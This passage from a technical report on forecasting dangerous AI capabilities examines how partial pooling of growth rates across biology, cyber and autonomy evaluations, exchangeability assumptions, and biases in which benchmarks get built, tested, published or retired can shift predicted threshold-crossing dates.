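The last column gives the likelihood of each τ, which is how probable the three observed rates are under that τ, relative to their probability under the best-fitting τ of about 0.8. The data count against a τ of 0.1 but hardly distinguish 0.5 from 1, and a τ of 2 has nearly half the likelihood of the best-fitting value. A rough 95% interval for τ runs from 0.13 to 4, a factor of about 30. Depending on where τ falls in that interval, biology could cross its threshold in a year and a half or in almost four years.

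The forecast therefore depends heavily on the prior on τ. The analyst must choose the scale of Gelman's half-t priors. Suppose one analyst thinks AI progress is mostly general and picks a scale of 0.25, which puts half the prior probability on values of τ below 0.19. Another has no strong view and picks 2.5, which puts half below 1.9. From the same three growth rates, the first analyst gets about a 60% chance that biology crosses its threshold within two years, and the second gets about 30%.

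Both priors are defensible, since the two comparisons of cyber with autonomy pointed to spreads of 0.2 and 1.4. A developer that starts preparing once the chance passes 50% would act on only one of the two forecasts. An analyst who publishes a pooled forecast should at least show how it changes across several values of τ.

### Would harmless benchmarks help?

One remedy is to add more groups to the model, such as mathematics, coding and science benchmarks, whose growth rates can be estimated from longer records than those of dangerous-capability evaluations. Even if the analyst knew every growth rate exactly, a 95% interval for τ with three groups would run from about half the observed spread to over six times it. With nine groups, the interval would run from two-thirds of the observed spread to about twice it.

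The agent study gives a realistic idea of how precisely the spread between groups can be estimated from nine groups. Its interval for the spread between benchmarks runs from 1.39 to 4.21, a factor of three. The interval for scaffolds spans a factor of almost 30, even though there were more scaffolds than benchmarks, because most scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark. Added groups need results from many of the same models to be of much use.

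Adding groups also changes the common mean. In a rough example based on METR's 2025 figures, eight harmless series evenly spread between 2 and 6 doublings a year have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Using those values for μ and τ puts biology's crossing 2.3 years away. Including self-driving, at 0.6 doublings a year, lowers the mean to 3.6 and raises the standard deviation to 1.7. This delays the forecast crossing by about five months, to 2.7 years away, even though self-driving has no obvious connection to biology.

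These spreads are probably too large, because they include the noise in METR's estimates. Still, growth rates this varied would rule out a τ of 0.1 and the resulting forecast of a crossing in a year and a half. Adding harmless benchmarks might mainly show that the analyst should pool less. It would also measure the spread among the added benchmarks, which is useful only if dangerous capabilities vary to a similar extent.

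More biology results would make the forecast less dependent on τ. With biology's growth rate at 1.0 and its standard error at 0.8, the crossing is 2.0 years away at a τ of 0.5 and 3.5 years away at a τ of 2. If the standard error were 0.3 and the growth rate were unchanged, those figures would be 3.1 and 3.9 years. METR's list of possible future experiments includes dangerous-capability benchmarks such as CVE-Bench, on exploiting software vulnerabilities, and ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols.

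## When the domains are not exchangeable

The spread τ describes how much domains differ when nobody can say in advance which will be fast and which slow. Often an analyst knows something relevant, for example that a developer has removed hacking material from a model's training data. A pooled model that leaves this out will move its estimate for the affected domain towards a mean that doesn't apply, even if the analyst has chosen the right τ.

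### What exchangeability requires

Exchangeability describes only what the analyst knows, so cyber and biology can be exchangeable even if they differ in the harm they involve, how evaluators test them and how fast they are improving. Before seeing the data, the analyst only has to consider growth rates of 2 for cyber and 3 for biology exactly as likely as the reverse.

A theorem Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 connects this symmetry to the two-level model. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) states it for an infinite sequence. If reordering the sequence never changes its probability, then the values are independent draws from some unknown distribution Θ, given Θ. In the two-level model, Θ is the normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. An analyst who accepts the symmetry therefore has a reason to treat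 growth rates as draws from a common distribution, but has to assume separately that this distribution is normal.

With only three domains, the analyst must be able to treat them as the start of a long list of similar ones. That assumption could fail if developers divide a fixed training budget between domains, so that faster growth in one means slower growth in another. The growth rates would then be negatively correlated, which Lin and colleagues point out is impossible in an infinite exchangeable sequence. They work with a test of academic subjects, where a model that is good at abstract algebra is probably good at formal logic too.

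An analyst could check for such a trade-off by testing whether developers whose models improve unusually fast in cyber tend to have slower improvement in biology. The check should use the raw growth rates, not their deviations from the average of the three domains. Those deviations always add up to zero, so their average correlation is −0.5 even when the raw rates are unrelated.

When the analyst knows of a difference, the usual solution is to add it to the model as a predictor z:

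θ = μ + βz + u

For example, z could be the share of a domain's tasks that a computer can check. Only the leftover differences u now need to be exchangeable, not the domains themselves. Statisticians call this conditional exchangeability. In the baseball example, Roberto Clemente's average from earlier seasons would have been a useful predictor. With it included, the formula would have moved his estimate towards the average for strong hitters.

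### Jumps and training choices in cyber

In 2026, performance on cyber evaluations rose sharply above its earlier trend. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the April results of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps since AISI began testing in 2023. By July, Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend on the Cyber index, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had been four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Epoch AI thought the break in the trend made it hard to predict how long open-weight models would now take to catch up.

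A jump like this can distort a pooled forecast for other domains. Suppose a cyber series covers two years, and the models from the last fifth of that period are two doublings above the old line. A straight line fitted to all the points will be steeper by about one doubling a year. In the original three-domain example, cyber has a 28% weight in biology's pooled growth rate, so that rate rises from 1.97 to about 2.25 doublings a year, and the forecast biology crossing comes three months earlier. The earlier forecast is useful if the jump came from a general advance that will soon reach biology, but it is a false alarm if the cause was specific to cyber.

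Developers can also deliberately slow progress in one domain. The Chinese company Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier Kimi K3 much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the extra training covered hundreds of domains and produced gains in all of them. However, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of tasks. A version of the new model trained with that material solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%.

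The cuts removed 0.80 of a 2.95 gain in log-odds, or about 27%. If the test had a slope of 0.12 on the common ability scale, this loss would equal almost seven points of ability, or nearly six months of general progress. An analyst who knew only the model's general ability would therefore overestimate its cyber score. The cuts would delay the crossing date only if Moonshot had the best model or the leading developers made similar cuts. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same test.

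Z.ai, another Chinese company, moved cyber in the opposite direction. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training because the two models have the same base. The gains varied a lot between tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building browser exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 1.31 |
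| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 0.86 |
| CyberGym (crashing programs with known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 0.48 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 54.7% | 62.5% | 0.32 |

Some of this variation comes from differences in the tests' slopes. Still, the rise on ExploitBench was nearly three times that on the other cyber test, so even "cyber" may be too broad a group to have a single growth rate.

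Whether these gains are evidence about biology depends on their cause. The model card calls the new cyber ability "emergent" and reports that it "developed faster than we expected" as Z.ai increased post-training. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks. Both accounts may be partly right. If the gains are a side effect of general training, similar gains could well appear in biology, and a pooled model should update its forecasts across domains. Gains from practising cyber tasks are much weaker evidence about biology, and a forecaster outside the company usually can't tell how much of the improvement came from each.

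### Refusals, elicitation and hands-on work

Measured ability can also differ from real ability by different amounts in each domain, for example because models refuse some tasks. If a model could solve 60% of a set of tasks but refuses a quarter of them, it scores 45%. On a test with a slope of 0.12, this looks like a loss of five points of ability. A constant refusal rate mostly affects the measured level of ability and does little harm to a pooled growth rate. But if a developer's safeguards went from refusing no biology tasks to refusing a quarter of them within a year, they would hide over a third of that year's progress at the general rate of 14 points.

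Refusal rates vary by domain and by the wording of the request. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of three American models without system-level safeguards, such as filters, but with their trained refusal behavior intact. A forecaster who combines these results with scores from the public versions could mistake a change in safeguards for a change in ability.

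Elicitation has a similar effect. In Z.ai's tests on ExploitGym, increasing the time limit from two hours to six raised GLM-5.3's total from 105 solved tasks to 130, but nearly doubled Kimi K3's, from 36 to 70. AISI did no model-specific elicitation for the open-weight models it tested, so it thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. If cyber evaluators raise their time limits every year and biology evaluators don't, cyber capabilities will seem to grow faster than they really do.

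Laboratory skill can also limit success in biology, and better prompting can't remove that limit. Suppose a novice succeeds only if the AI's advice is right and the novice carries out the laboratory steps correctly, which only one in ten can do. As the chance of good advice rises from 50% to 95%, the success rate rises from 5% to 9.5%, and it can never exceed 10%. A growth rate borrowed from cyber might forecast a date for 50% success, even though novices would never reach it on these assumptions. The novices' success rates of 5 to 7% in the bench trial are compatible with such a limit. The limit could rise if AI models became better at coaching people through laboratory work or if robots did more of it, so an analyst should give it a range of values.

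### When biology is the fast domain

In the earlier invented example, biology's own data suggested slow growth, and pooling produced an earlier warning. If biology is growing fast, pooling delays the warning instead. Suppose its estimated growth rate is 4.5 doublings a year instead of 1.0 and everything else stays the same, including the standard error of 0.8, the τ of 0.5 and the threshold four doublings away.

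Based on biology's data alone, the crossing is then 0.89 years away. The common mean is 2.87, and biology's own estimate again gets a weight of 0.28, so the pooled growth rate is 3.33 and the crossing is 1.20 years away. If the fast estimate is right, pooling delays the warning by almost four months.

Four months is most of the six that a developer might need to prepare safeguards. Pooling also lowers the estimated chance of a crossing within a year from 73%, based on biology's data alone, to 9%, so a developer that acts when this chance passes 50% would not yet act. The pooled 95% interval for the growth rate runs from 2.35 to 4.31 and excludes the true value of 4.5.

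Before the crossing, nobody can know that 4.5 is right. If the domains are exchangeable with a τ of 0.5, an estimate this high is probably too high by chance, and 3.33 is the better forecast. The pooled estimate is wrong only if something the model leaves out makes progress in biology fast. For example, a developer might have started training its models heavily on laboratory planning, as Z.ai did with cyber tasks.

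### Predictors, heavy tails and change points

When the analyst knows why the domains differ, the best remedy is to add that reason to the model as a predictor. Cancer researchers faced a similar problem in trials whose patients had different prognoses. In *Accounting for patient heterogeneity in phase II clinical trials*, Wathen, Thall and colleagues (2008) warned that designs that treat patients as alike are likely to lead to incorrect conclusions when the patients differ, and proposed models that include the differences.

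The data can support very few predictors that describe whole domains. If z is 1 for biology and 0 for cyber and autonomy, only the biology results can determine β. Unless the analyst has a prior for β, the biology forecast then uses no information from the other domains and is the same as a separate trend fit.

Predictors for individual AI models are more promising, because there are many more models than domains. In the model that combines general ability with a domain deviation, the deviation of model m in domain d becomes

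δ_{m,d} = h_d x_m + γ z_{m,d} + error

where z_{m,d} might record whether the developer filtered that domain's training data or whether safeguards were on during the test. The comparison of two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro is a direct estimate of one such effect, −0.80 in log-odds, though for one filter and one test. Few developers publish comparisons like this, and outside forecasters often don't know what a model's training included.

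If the analyst suspects that one domain is unusual but doesn't know which or why, it can help to model growth rates with a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a t distribution, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does. The normal distribution's pull towards the mean keeps increasing with distance, whereas the pull of a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.5 is strongest when a domain's true rate is 0.87 doublings a year from the mean, and weakens beyond that.

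With the common mean held at 2.59, its value from cyber and autonomy alone, a normal distribution moves biology's estimate from 4.5 to 3.12, and the t distribution moves it to 3.44. The crossing is 1.28 years away under the normal distribution and 1.16 under the t. The improvement is small because biology's data are so noisy that an ordinary domain could easily have produced them.

Change points handle differences over time by letting a trend jump to a new level, change slope or do both at a date the analyst specifies or estimates. This keeps a single jump in cyber from raising cyber's fitted growth rate for the whole period and, through pooling, biology's. A model of several domains can also divide each jump into a shared part and a domain-specific part. The acceleration around the 2024 reasoning models appeared in several measures at once, so its shared part should be large. The shared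 part of the 2026 cyber jump is much less certain.

Soon after a change, there are few points on the new trend line. Suppose cyber has just jumped two doublings and its next threshold is four doublings away. If the growth rate is still 2.1 doublings a year, the crossing is 1.9 years away, but if the jump was the start of growth at twice that rate, it is just under one year away. Results from one or two new models aren't enough to tell which is true, so the forecast has to include both.

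### Mixing pooled and separate estimates

Another remedy comes from basket trials, which test one drug on patients who have different types of cancer but share a genetic change. Each tumour type is a "basket" with few patients, so pooling is attractive. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, proposed a mixture that lets each group be either exchangeable with the others or separate from them. *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing* gives the formula for drug response rates, and the version for growth rates is simpler:

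- with prior probability π, θ comes from the common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ
- with prior probability 1 − π, θ comes from its own distribution with mean m and standard deviation v, which the analyst chooses in advance

The data then change the probability that the group is exchangeable. If f₁ is the probability density of the observed rate under the common distribution, and f₂ is its density under the separate one, the new probability is

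π f₁ / (π f₁ + (1 − π) f₂)

In the fast biology example, we assume equal prior weights (π = 0.5) and a separate distribution with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2. For simplicity, we also treat cyber and autonomy as exchangeable with each other. If biology is exchangeable with them, its predicted measured rate is 2.59, with a standard deviation of 1.02. Under the separate distribution, it is 2.5, with a standard deviation of 2.15. A result of 4.5 has a density of 0.068 under the first prediction and 0.120 under the second, so the probability that biology is exchangeable falls from 0.5 to about 0.36.

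The growth rate is 3.33 if biology is exchangeable and 4.22 if it isn't. Their weighted average is 3.90, and the crossing is about 1.03 years away.

| Method | Growth rate | Years to crossing | Chance of crossing within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology alone | 4.50 ± 0.80 | 0.89 | 73% |
| Mixture | 3.90 ± 0.79 | 1.03 | 43% |
| Partial pooling | 3.33 ± 0.50 | 1.20 | 9% |

The mixture recovers more than half of the lost warning time. Its error bar is about as wide as the one from biology alone, which is reasonable when the analyst isn't sure whether the other domains are relevant. The mixture would still fall just short of a 50% trigger.

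The mixture also weakens pooling in cases where pooling gave an earlier warning. With biology's original growth rate of 1.0, the exchangeable weight is 0.45 and the forecast crossing is 2.6 years away, compared with 2.0 years under partial pooling.

The analyst's choices still matter a great deal because one noisy result can't move the weights far. Raising the prior probability of exchangeability from 50% to 80% puts the fast biology crossing 1.11 years away, and lowering it to 20% puts it 0.97 years away. Making the separate distribution very wide also favors exchangeability, because it spreads the probability so thinly that every particular result becomes unlikely under that distribution. Setting the width v to 20, for example, raises the exchangeable weight to 0.77 and puts the crossing 1.11 years away. A very wide distribution is therefore less cautious than it may seem, and an analyst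 should choose one that covers realistic growth rates and little else.

Statisticians have developed models that don't require all groups to be fully exchangeable. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* models a drug's benefit and its toxicity, and lets a group be exchangeable on one but not the other. A similar model for AI forecasting could pool biology's growth rate with those of other domains while estimating its current gap from general ability separately. *Borrowing Strength with Nonexchangeable Priors over Subpopulations*, from 2012, divides disease subtypes into clusters at random and pools within each cluster. This approach seems better suited to dozens of benchmarks than to three domains.

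### False positives in cancer trials

Cancer trials provide evidence on pooling groups that differ. In 2013, Berry, Broglio and colleagues compared running an independent trial for each patient group with running a single trial that pools the groups in a hierarchical model (*Bayesian hierarchical modeling of patient subpopulations*). *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) describes the MyPathway study, in which the response to one drug combination differed greatly between tumour types that shared the same genetic marker.

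When that happens, the responsive groups pull up the estimates for the unresponsive ones, and investigators may conclude that the drug works where it doesn't. Freidlin and Korn showed in 2013 that trials with ten or fewer groups have too little information to determine how much to pool. Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, confirmed this with simulations of four tumour types with up to 30 patients each. They designed the trial for a 10% false-positive rate, but the standard hierarchical model could raise it to over 50%.

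The data points for estimating the between-group spread are the groups, not the patients, so adding more patients doesn't solve the problem. Likewise, running a thousand more cyber tasks would still leave only three domains from which to estimate τ.

The invented example has a similar false-alarm rate. Suppose biology's true growth rate is 1.0 and an analyst sounds an alarm when the forecast chance of a crossing within two years passes 50%. Cyber and autonomy keep their estimates of 2.1 and 3.0, while biology's estimate varies by chance with a standard error of 0.8. A forecast from biology alone gives a false alarm 11% of the time, and partial pooling raises this to 46%. The mixture lowers it to 26%, still more than double the rate without pooling.

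Chu and Yuan responded by replacing the estimated variance between groups with a rule set before the trial. The rule sets the variance to e^(a + b log T), where T is a standard chi-squared measure of how much the groups' response rates differ. They choose a and b by simulation, so that similar groups pool strongly and dissimilar ones hardly at all. In their example b is 6.83, so doubling T multiplies the variance by more than 100. The rule lowered the false positive rate considerably, although it still reached 20% in some scenarios.

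For AI, one overall measure can't identify the odd domain out. In the fast biology example, the three growth rates differ far more than chance would explain, but more of that difference comes from the gap between cyber and autonomy than from biology.

An alternative to the mixture is to measure how much each pair of groups differs and share less information between dissimilar ones. *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial* tested this method in simulations, where it had smaller errors than both the standard hierarchical model and the mixture in nearly all scenarios. Its advantage was clearest when the groups differed widely. When they differed only a little, the two older methods also worked well.

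Some statisticians question whether a strict limit on false positives is the right goal. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* quotes the argument that the error rate calculated by assuming a drug has no effect matters less when earlier data make that assumption unlikely. It gives the example of belimumab, a lupus drug that American regulators approved for children based on a trial with 93 patients and evidence borrowed from two large adult trials.

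That reply is convincing when there is good evidence that the groups are alike, as there may be for children and adults with the same disease. It is less convincing for biology and cyber because nobody has established that their growth rates are similar. A government may still accept more false alarms about biology because missing a real crossing would be much worse than a false alarm. This alone isn't a reason to pool, since the government could also get more alarms by lowering its trigger on a separate forecast.

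Analysts need to test whatever rule they choose on cases where some domains are fast and others slow. *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* distinguishes between weak control, which limits false positives when the drug works for no group, and strong control, which limits them whichever groups the drug works for. A rule that rarely gives false alarms when every domain is slow could still give many about a slow biology domain pooled with a fast cyber one. *Information borrowing in phase II randomized dose-ranging clinical trials in oncology* (2026) reported simulations in which the planners' assumptions were wrong. In them, the borrowing methods generally identified the right doses less often than two other designs, and their false-positive rates exceeded the intended 10%.

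Forecasters can easily do as these trials did and fix the prior weights before seeing the results. Otherwise, an analyst who sees a growth rate of 4.5 and then decides how exchangeable biology is with the other domains can get almost any crossing time between 0.89 and 1.20 years.

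## How the choice of evaluations biases a pooled forecast

Fixing the prior weights in advance doesn't correct for choices other people made before the analyst saw any data, such as which tests to build, which models to run on them, which results to publish and which tests to retire. If any of those choices depended on how fast models were improving, the results will misrepresent the capabilities being forecast.

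### Which tests get built

Few people want to spend months building a benchmark that every model will fail for years. In its comparison of time horizons across domains, METR suggests that benchmark designers plausibly favour areas likely to see progress soon after publication, which would make growth look faster than it is across all areas. This remains a suggestion because there are no growth rates for benchmarks that were never built. METR also notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train models on similar tasks, which also makes growth look faster.

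Choosing tasks because today's models fail them has a similar effect. Suppose a designer tries 200 tasks on a model that has an even chance of passing each one, and keeps the 100 or so that it fails. The model's recorded score is zero, but an equally able model would score about 50%, so the next release will appear to improve sharply even if it is no more capable.

The direction of the bias is unknown for areas where models are still very weak. METR had only one such area, computer use, and could not tell whether areas like it would catch up or stagnate. The selection may also be weaker for dangerous-capability evaluations, because governments have reason to test for a catastrophic ability even when progress is slow.

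Common benchmarks contain very few questions about the three risk domains. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into the risk categories of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. About one question in 3,700 fell into these domains, with 31 on offensive cyber, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, five on autonomy and none on AI research.

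The count exaggerates the gap somewhat. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests because they saw little direct relevance to safety, although coding tests give some evidence about autonomy. They also left out SecureBio's biology tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used. Still, only two of the 59 benchmarks on Epoch AI's current list focus on cyber, and apparently none are devoted to biology. A general ability score from these benchmarks therefore mostly reflects other skills.

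The choice of tests can change the apparent trend. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four metrics and found one in all but WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused their recent training on such restricted conditions, which may be why WeirdML showed no acceleration. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected.

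Ho and colleagues tested how much their estimate of progress depended on their choice of benchmarks. They recalculated it 100 times, dropping some benchmarks at random each time. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the runs fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single benchmark, but it doesn't rule out bias in the full set, because a random sample of the existing tests has the same bias.

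### A mean that is too high and a spread that is too small

In an invented example, growth rates across all the tests anyone could build follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 1. Designers build only the tests with growth rates above 2. For a normal distribution cut at its mean, the upper half has a mean of

2 + √(2/π) ≈ 2.80

and a standard deviation of

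√(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.60

An analyst who has only the tests that were built therefore overestimates the common mean and underestimates the between-domain spread τ. The low estimate of τ makes the model put more weight on the inflated mean.

Suppose biology was exempt from this selection because evaluators would have tested it no matter how slow its progress was. As in the earlier examples, its measured growth rate is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.8, and its threshold is four doublings away. The table shows the two errors separately, with the common mean and spread taken as known.

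| Common distribution | Biology's pooled growth rate | Years to crossing | Chance of crossing within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (mean 2, spread 1) | 1.39 | 2.9 | 16% |
| Only the mean wrong (2.8, 1) | 1.70 | 2.4 | 32% |
| Only the spread wrong (2, 0.6) | 1.64 | 2.4 | 23% |
| Both wrong (2.8, 0.6) | 2.15 | 1.9 | 62% |

Each error alone makes the forecast crossing about half a year earlier, and together they make it a year earlier. A developer that acts when the chance of a crossing passes 50% would act only when both errors are present.

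Real designers can't foresee growth rates this well. If their guesses have a correlation of 0.5 with the true rates and they build the tests in the top half of their guesses, the true growth rates of the built tests have a mean of 2.4 and a spread of 0.92. The forecast crossing is then 2.5 years away, about five months too early. The bias also depends on the biology test not having been selected for fast growth. If designers had built it only because its true growth rate was above 2, the low measurement would be due to chance and an early warning would be right.

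### Which models get tested

Leaving models out of a data set can bias the trend, and the direction of the bias depends on when those models were released. If a strong early model is missing, the trend starts too low and rises too steeply. METR notes that the earliest result on the LiveCodeBench leaderboard is for Claude 3 Haiku, although the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better. METR also found a likely case of this bias in mathematics, where a data set missing models from early 2024 showed faster growth than a more complete one. If five results are evenly spaced over two years and the first is one doubling too low, the estimated slope is too high by 0.4 doublings a year.

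Omitting the newest leading model makes the forecast crossing too late. The Epoch index can omit such a model because Epoch AI includes only models with at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9. If a new model has taken six tests and scored above 0.9 on three of them, it stays out of the index until someone runs it on another test that is hard enough.

The rule also makes some tests useful for longer than others. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so its expected scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9 over a range of about 21 ability points. Leading models gain 14 points a year and cross that range in a year and a half. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so its range is 55 points, which takes them almost four years to cross. A rule like this is still sensible, because models with few informative scores would have very uncertain positions.

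Analysts introduce further selection bias when they fit trends only to record-setting models. Some models set records partly by luck, so the fitted line tends to be too high. This makes the forecast crossing date slightly too early but hardly changes the estimated growth rate, unless luck plays a larger part in newer results.

### Which results get published

A developer that wants to attract customers has a reason to publish its best scores. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick results, and tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report scores regardless of the outcome. Fourteen of the 59 benchmarks in its index rely on scores from developers, including Cybench, which makes up half of the index's dedicated cyber coverage.

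Direct evidence that developers cherry-pick the benchmarks they report is weak. Ho and colleagues estimated models' ability twice, first using recent benchmarks that major developers had reported at least once, then using recent benchmarks they hadn't reported. The reported set gave estimates 0.12 units higher, or about two and a half months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. With only nine benchmarks in one group and ten in the other, the comparison could easily miss a modest bias.

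Taking the best of several results also raises scores. If a model's score varies by chance between settings with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the best of two settings will average 1.7 points above the model's mean score, and the best of five 3.5 points above. The Epoch index uses the highest score across settings, so it could overstate growth if evaluators try more settings on newer models.

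The direction of the bias is harder to guess for dangerous capabilities, since a high score may help sell a cyber product but may also alarm regulators or inform attackers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, lists selective testing and disclosure among the known problems. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) found that developers vary considerably in what they report, and suggests that security concerns may discourage developers from publishing example questions. If developers withhold their most worrying results, public forecasts will predict threshold crossings too late.

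Publishing test questions creates another bias, because developers can train on them. In a 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trailed closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. The researchers measured this lag at a series of score levels on each benchmark, as the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each level. They suspected that open-weight developers train on public test material or tune their models to it.

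Other factors could explain part of the difference. All three benchmarks in the reasoning category, where the gap was widest, were private. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and technical faults there can lower open models' scores. Some of the private tests were also partly exposed to closed-model developers, which could have widened the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber at six to seven months in October 2026, which falls between the two ranges.

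If training on public tests explained the whole difference of about four months, it would inflate the estimate of an open model's general ability by almost five points. An analyst who then compared that estimate with the model's score on a private biology test would conclude that biology lags by that much. The effect on the crossing date would be smaller, since closed models usually set the records.

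### Which tests get retired

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error to get a ratio, R. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top models are statistically indistinguishable. They found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated (an index of at least 0.7).

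That count depends heavily on how they estimate noise. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of questions as the sample size, so a test with 400 questions counts as if it had 20. If the top score on such a test is 90% and the fifth is 85%, the index is 0.79, or "high". With all 400 questions counted, it is only 0.01. Akhtar and colleagues report that switching to the full sample size keeps the benchmarks in a similar order but leaves only 18% in the same category. The index can also be high when several models have the same low score.

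A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private. This result doesn't contradict the comparison of open and closed models, because a benchmark can resist memorisation and still stop distinguishing the best models from one another.

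Discarding retired tests makes growth look slower, because tests with faster growth saturate sooner. Suppose that each year designers build equal numbers of tests with growth rates of 2 and 4 doublings a year, and each test lasts for eight doublings. The slow tests last four years and the fast ones two, so at any time there are twice as many slow tests in use. The mean growth rate of the tests in use is therefore 2.67 doublings a year, compared with 3 for all the tests built. An analyst can avoid this bias by keeping retired tests, as long as their final, saturated scores don't flatten the trend.

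Retiring tests may therefore partly cancel the bias from building tests in areas where progress is about to happen, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to say how much. If replacement tests cover different skills, the direction of the error is unknown.

### When two indices share a distortion

People often trust a trend because different measures agree on it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* treats the 2024 acceleration in the Epoch index as consistent with a smaller, 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons. A critic argued in 2026 that both accelerations may come from changes in the tests.

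Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. According to the critic, their slopes in the Epoch index average about 1.5 times those of older tests. Reasoning models are especially good at these skills, so the meaning of "general ability" may have shifted towards these models' strengths just as the models appeared.

METR's suite also combines two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. A project with many steps separates models more sharply than a single step does. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%, and its log-odds of success rise 1.4 times as much as they do for one step. Progress on METR's suite sped up at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks and moved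 on to the long ones, so steady progress could produce a bend in both measures.

The argument is stronger against METR's original method, which gives each model one slope across all tasks, than against the Epoch index, which estimates a slope for every benchmark. Steeper new tests therefore don't create an acceleration in the index by themselves. The index still assumes that every benchmark has a logistic curve, and the data don't establish this. Ho and colleagues got about equally good predictions from a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%.

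The best answer to the critic is that, in the three metrics that accelerated, Epoch AI got the most accurate predictions by fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models. If the acceleration came from the join between short and long tasks, it should affect any model that reaches the join, reasoning or not. This evidence is a weaker answer to the claim that the index has tilted towards reasoning, because such a tilt would favour reasoning models in particular.

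A direct check would be to estimate each model's ability using only tests older than the model. The critic expects this to reduce the estimated acceleration only slightly. The acceleration is therefore probably real for coding and mathematics, though perhaps overstated.

The critique matters more for pooling than for a separate trend fit. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the date when a model passes a fixed score, but it does change growth rates, which a pooled model treats as comparable across domains. Shared distortions also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose two growth rates each have an independent error of 0.2 and a shared error of 0.3. An analyst who treats all the error as independent will give their average a standard error of 0.25 instead of the correct 0.33.

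### Repairs and what they assume

If the analyst knows how designers chose the tests, the statistical model can include that choice. When only tests with growth rates above c exist, the probability density of an observed rate y is the ordinary normal density divided by the chance that a rate exceeds c:

f(y) / P(rate > c)

With enough tests and the right cut-off, fitting this formula recovers the original mean of 2 and spread of 1. But the fit assumes that the normal curve also describes the slow tests that nobody built. A population with a mean of 1 and a spread of 1.37 would give built tests a mean of 2.8 and a spread of 0.66, almost the same as the 0.60 in the example. With only a handful of tests, the analyst couldn't tell whether the true mean was 1 or 2.

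Using wider priors for untested areas requires less knowledge of how the evaluations were chosen. If the analyst in the example keeps the wrong mean of 2.8 but sets τ to 1.5, biology's pooled growth rate is 1.40 and its crossing is 2.9 years away, very close to the correct forecast. But the analyst has to pick a suitable width, and loses most of the benefit of pooling, because biology's standard error falls only from 0.80 to 0.71.

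Rerunning a fixed set of tests on every model, with the same tools and limits, deals with missing models and selective results. This works only if old models remain available, the questions haven't leaked, and the tests still distinguish the leading models. Akhtar and colleagues recommend periodic updates and advance criteria for revising or retiring tests. Updates conflict with keeping the set fixed. However, if the old and new tests measure the same ability, evaluators can connect the two series of results by running both tests on several of the same models before dropping the old ones.

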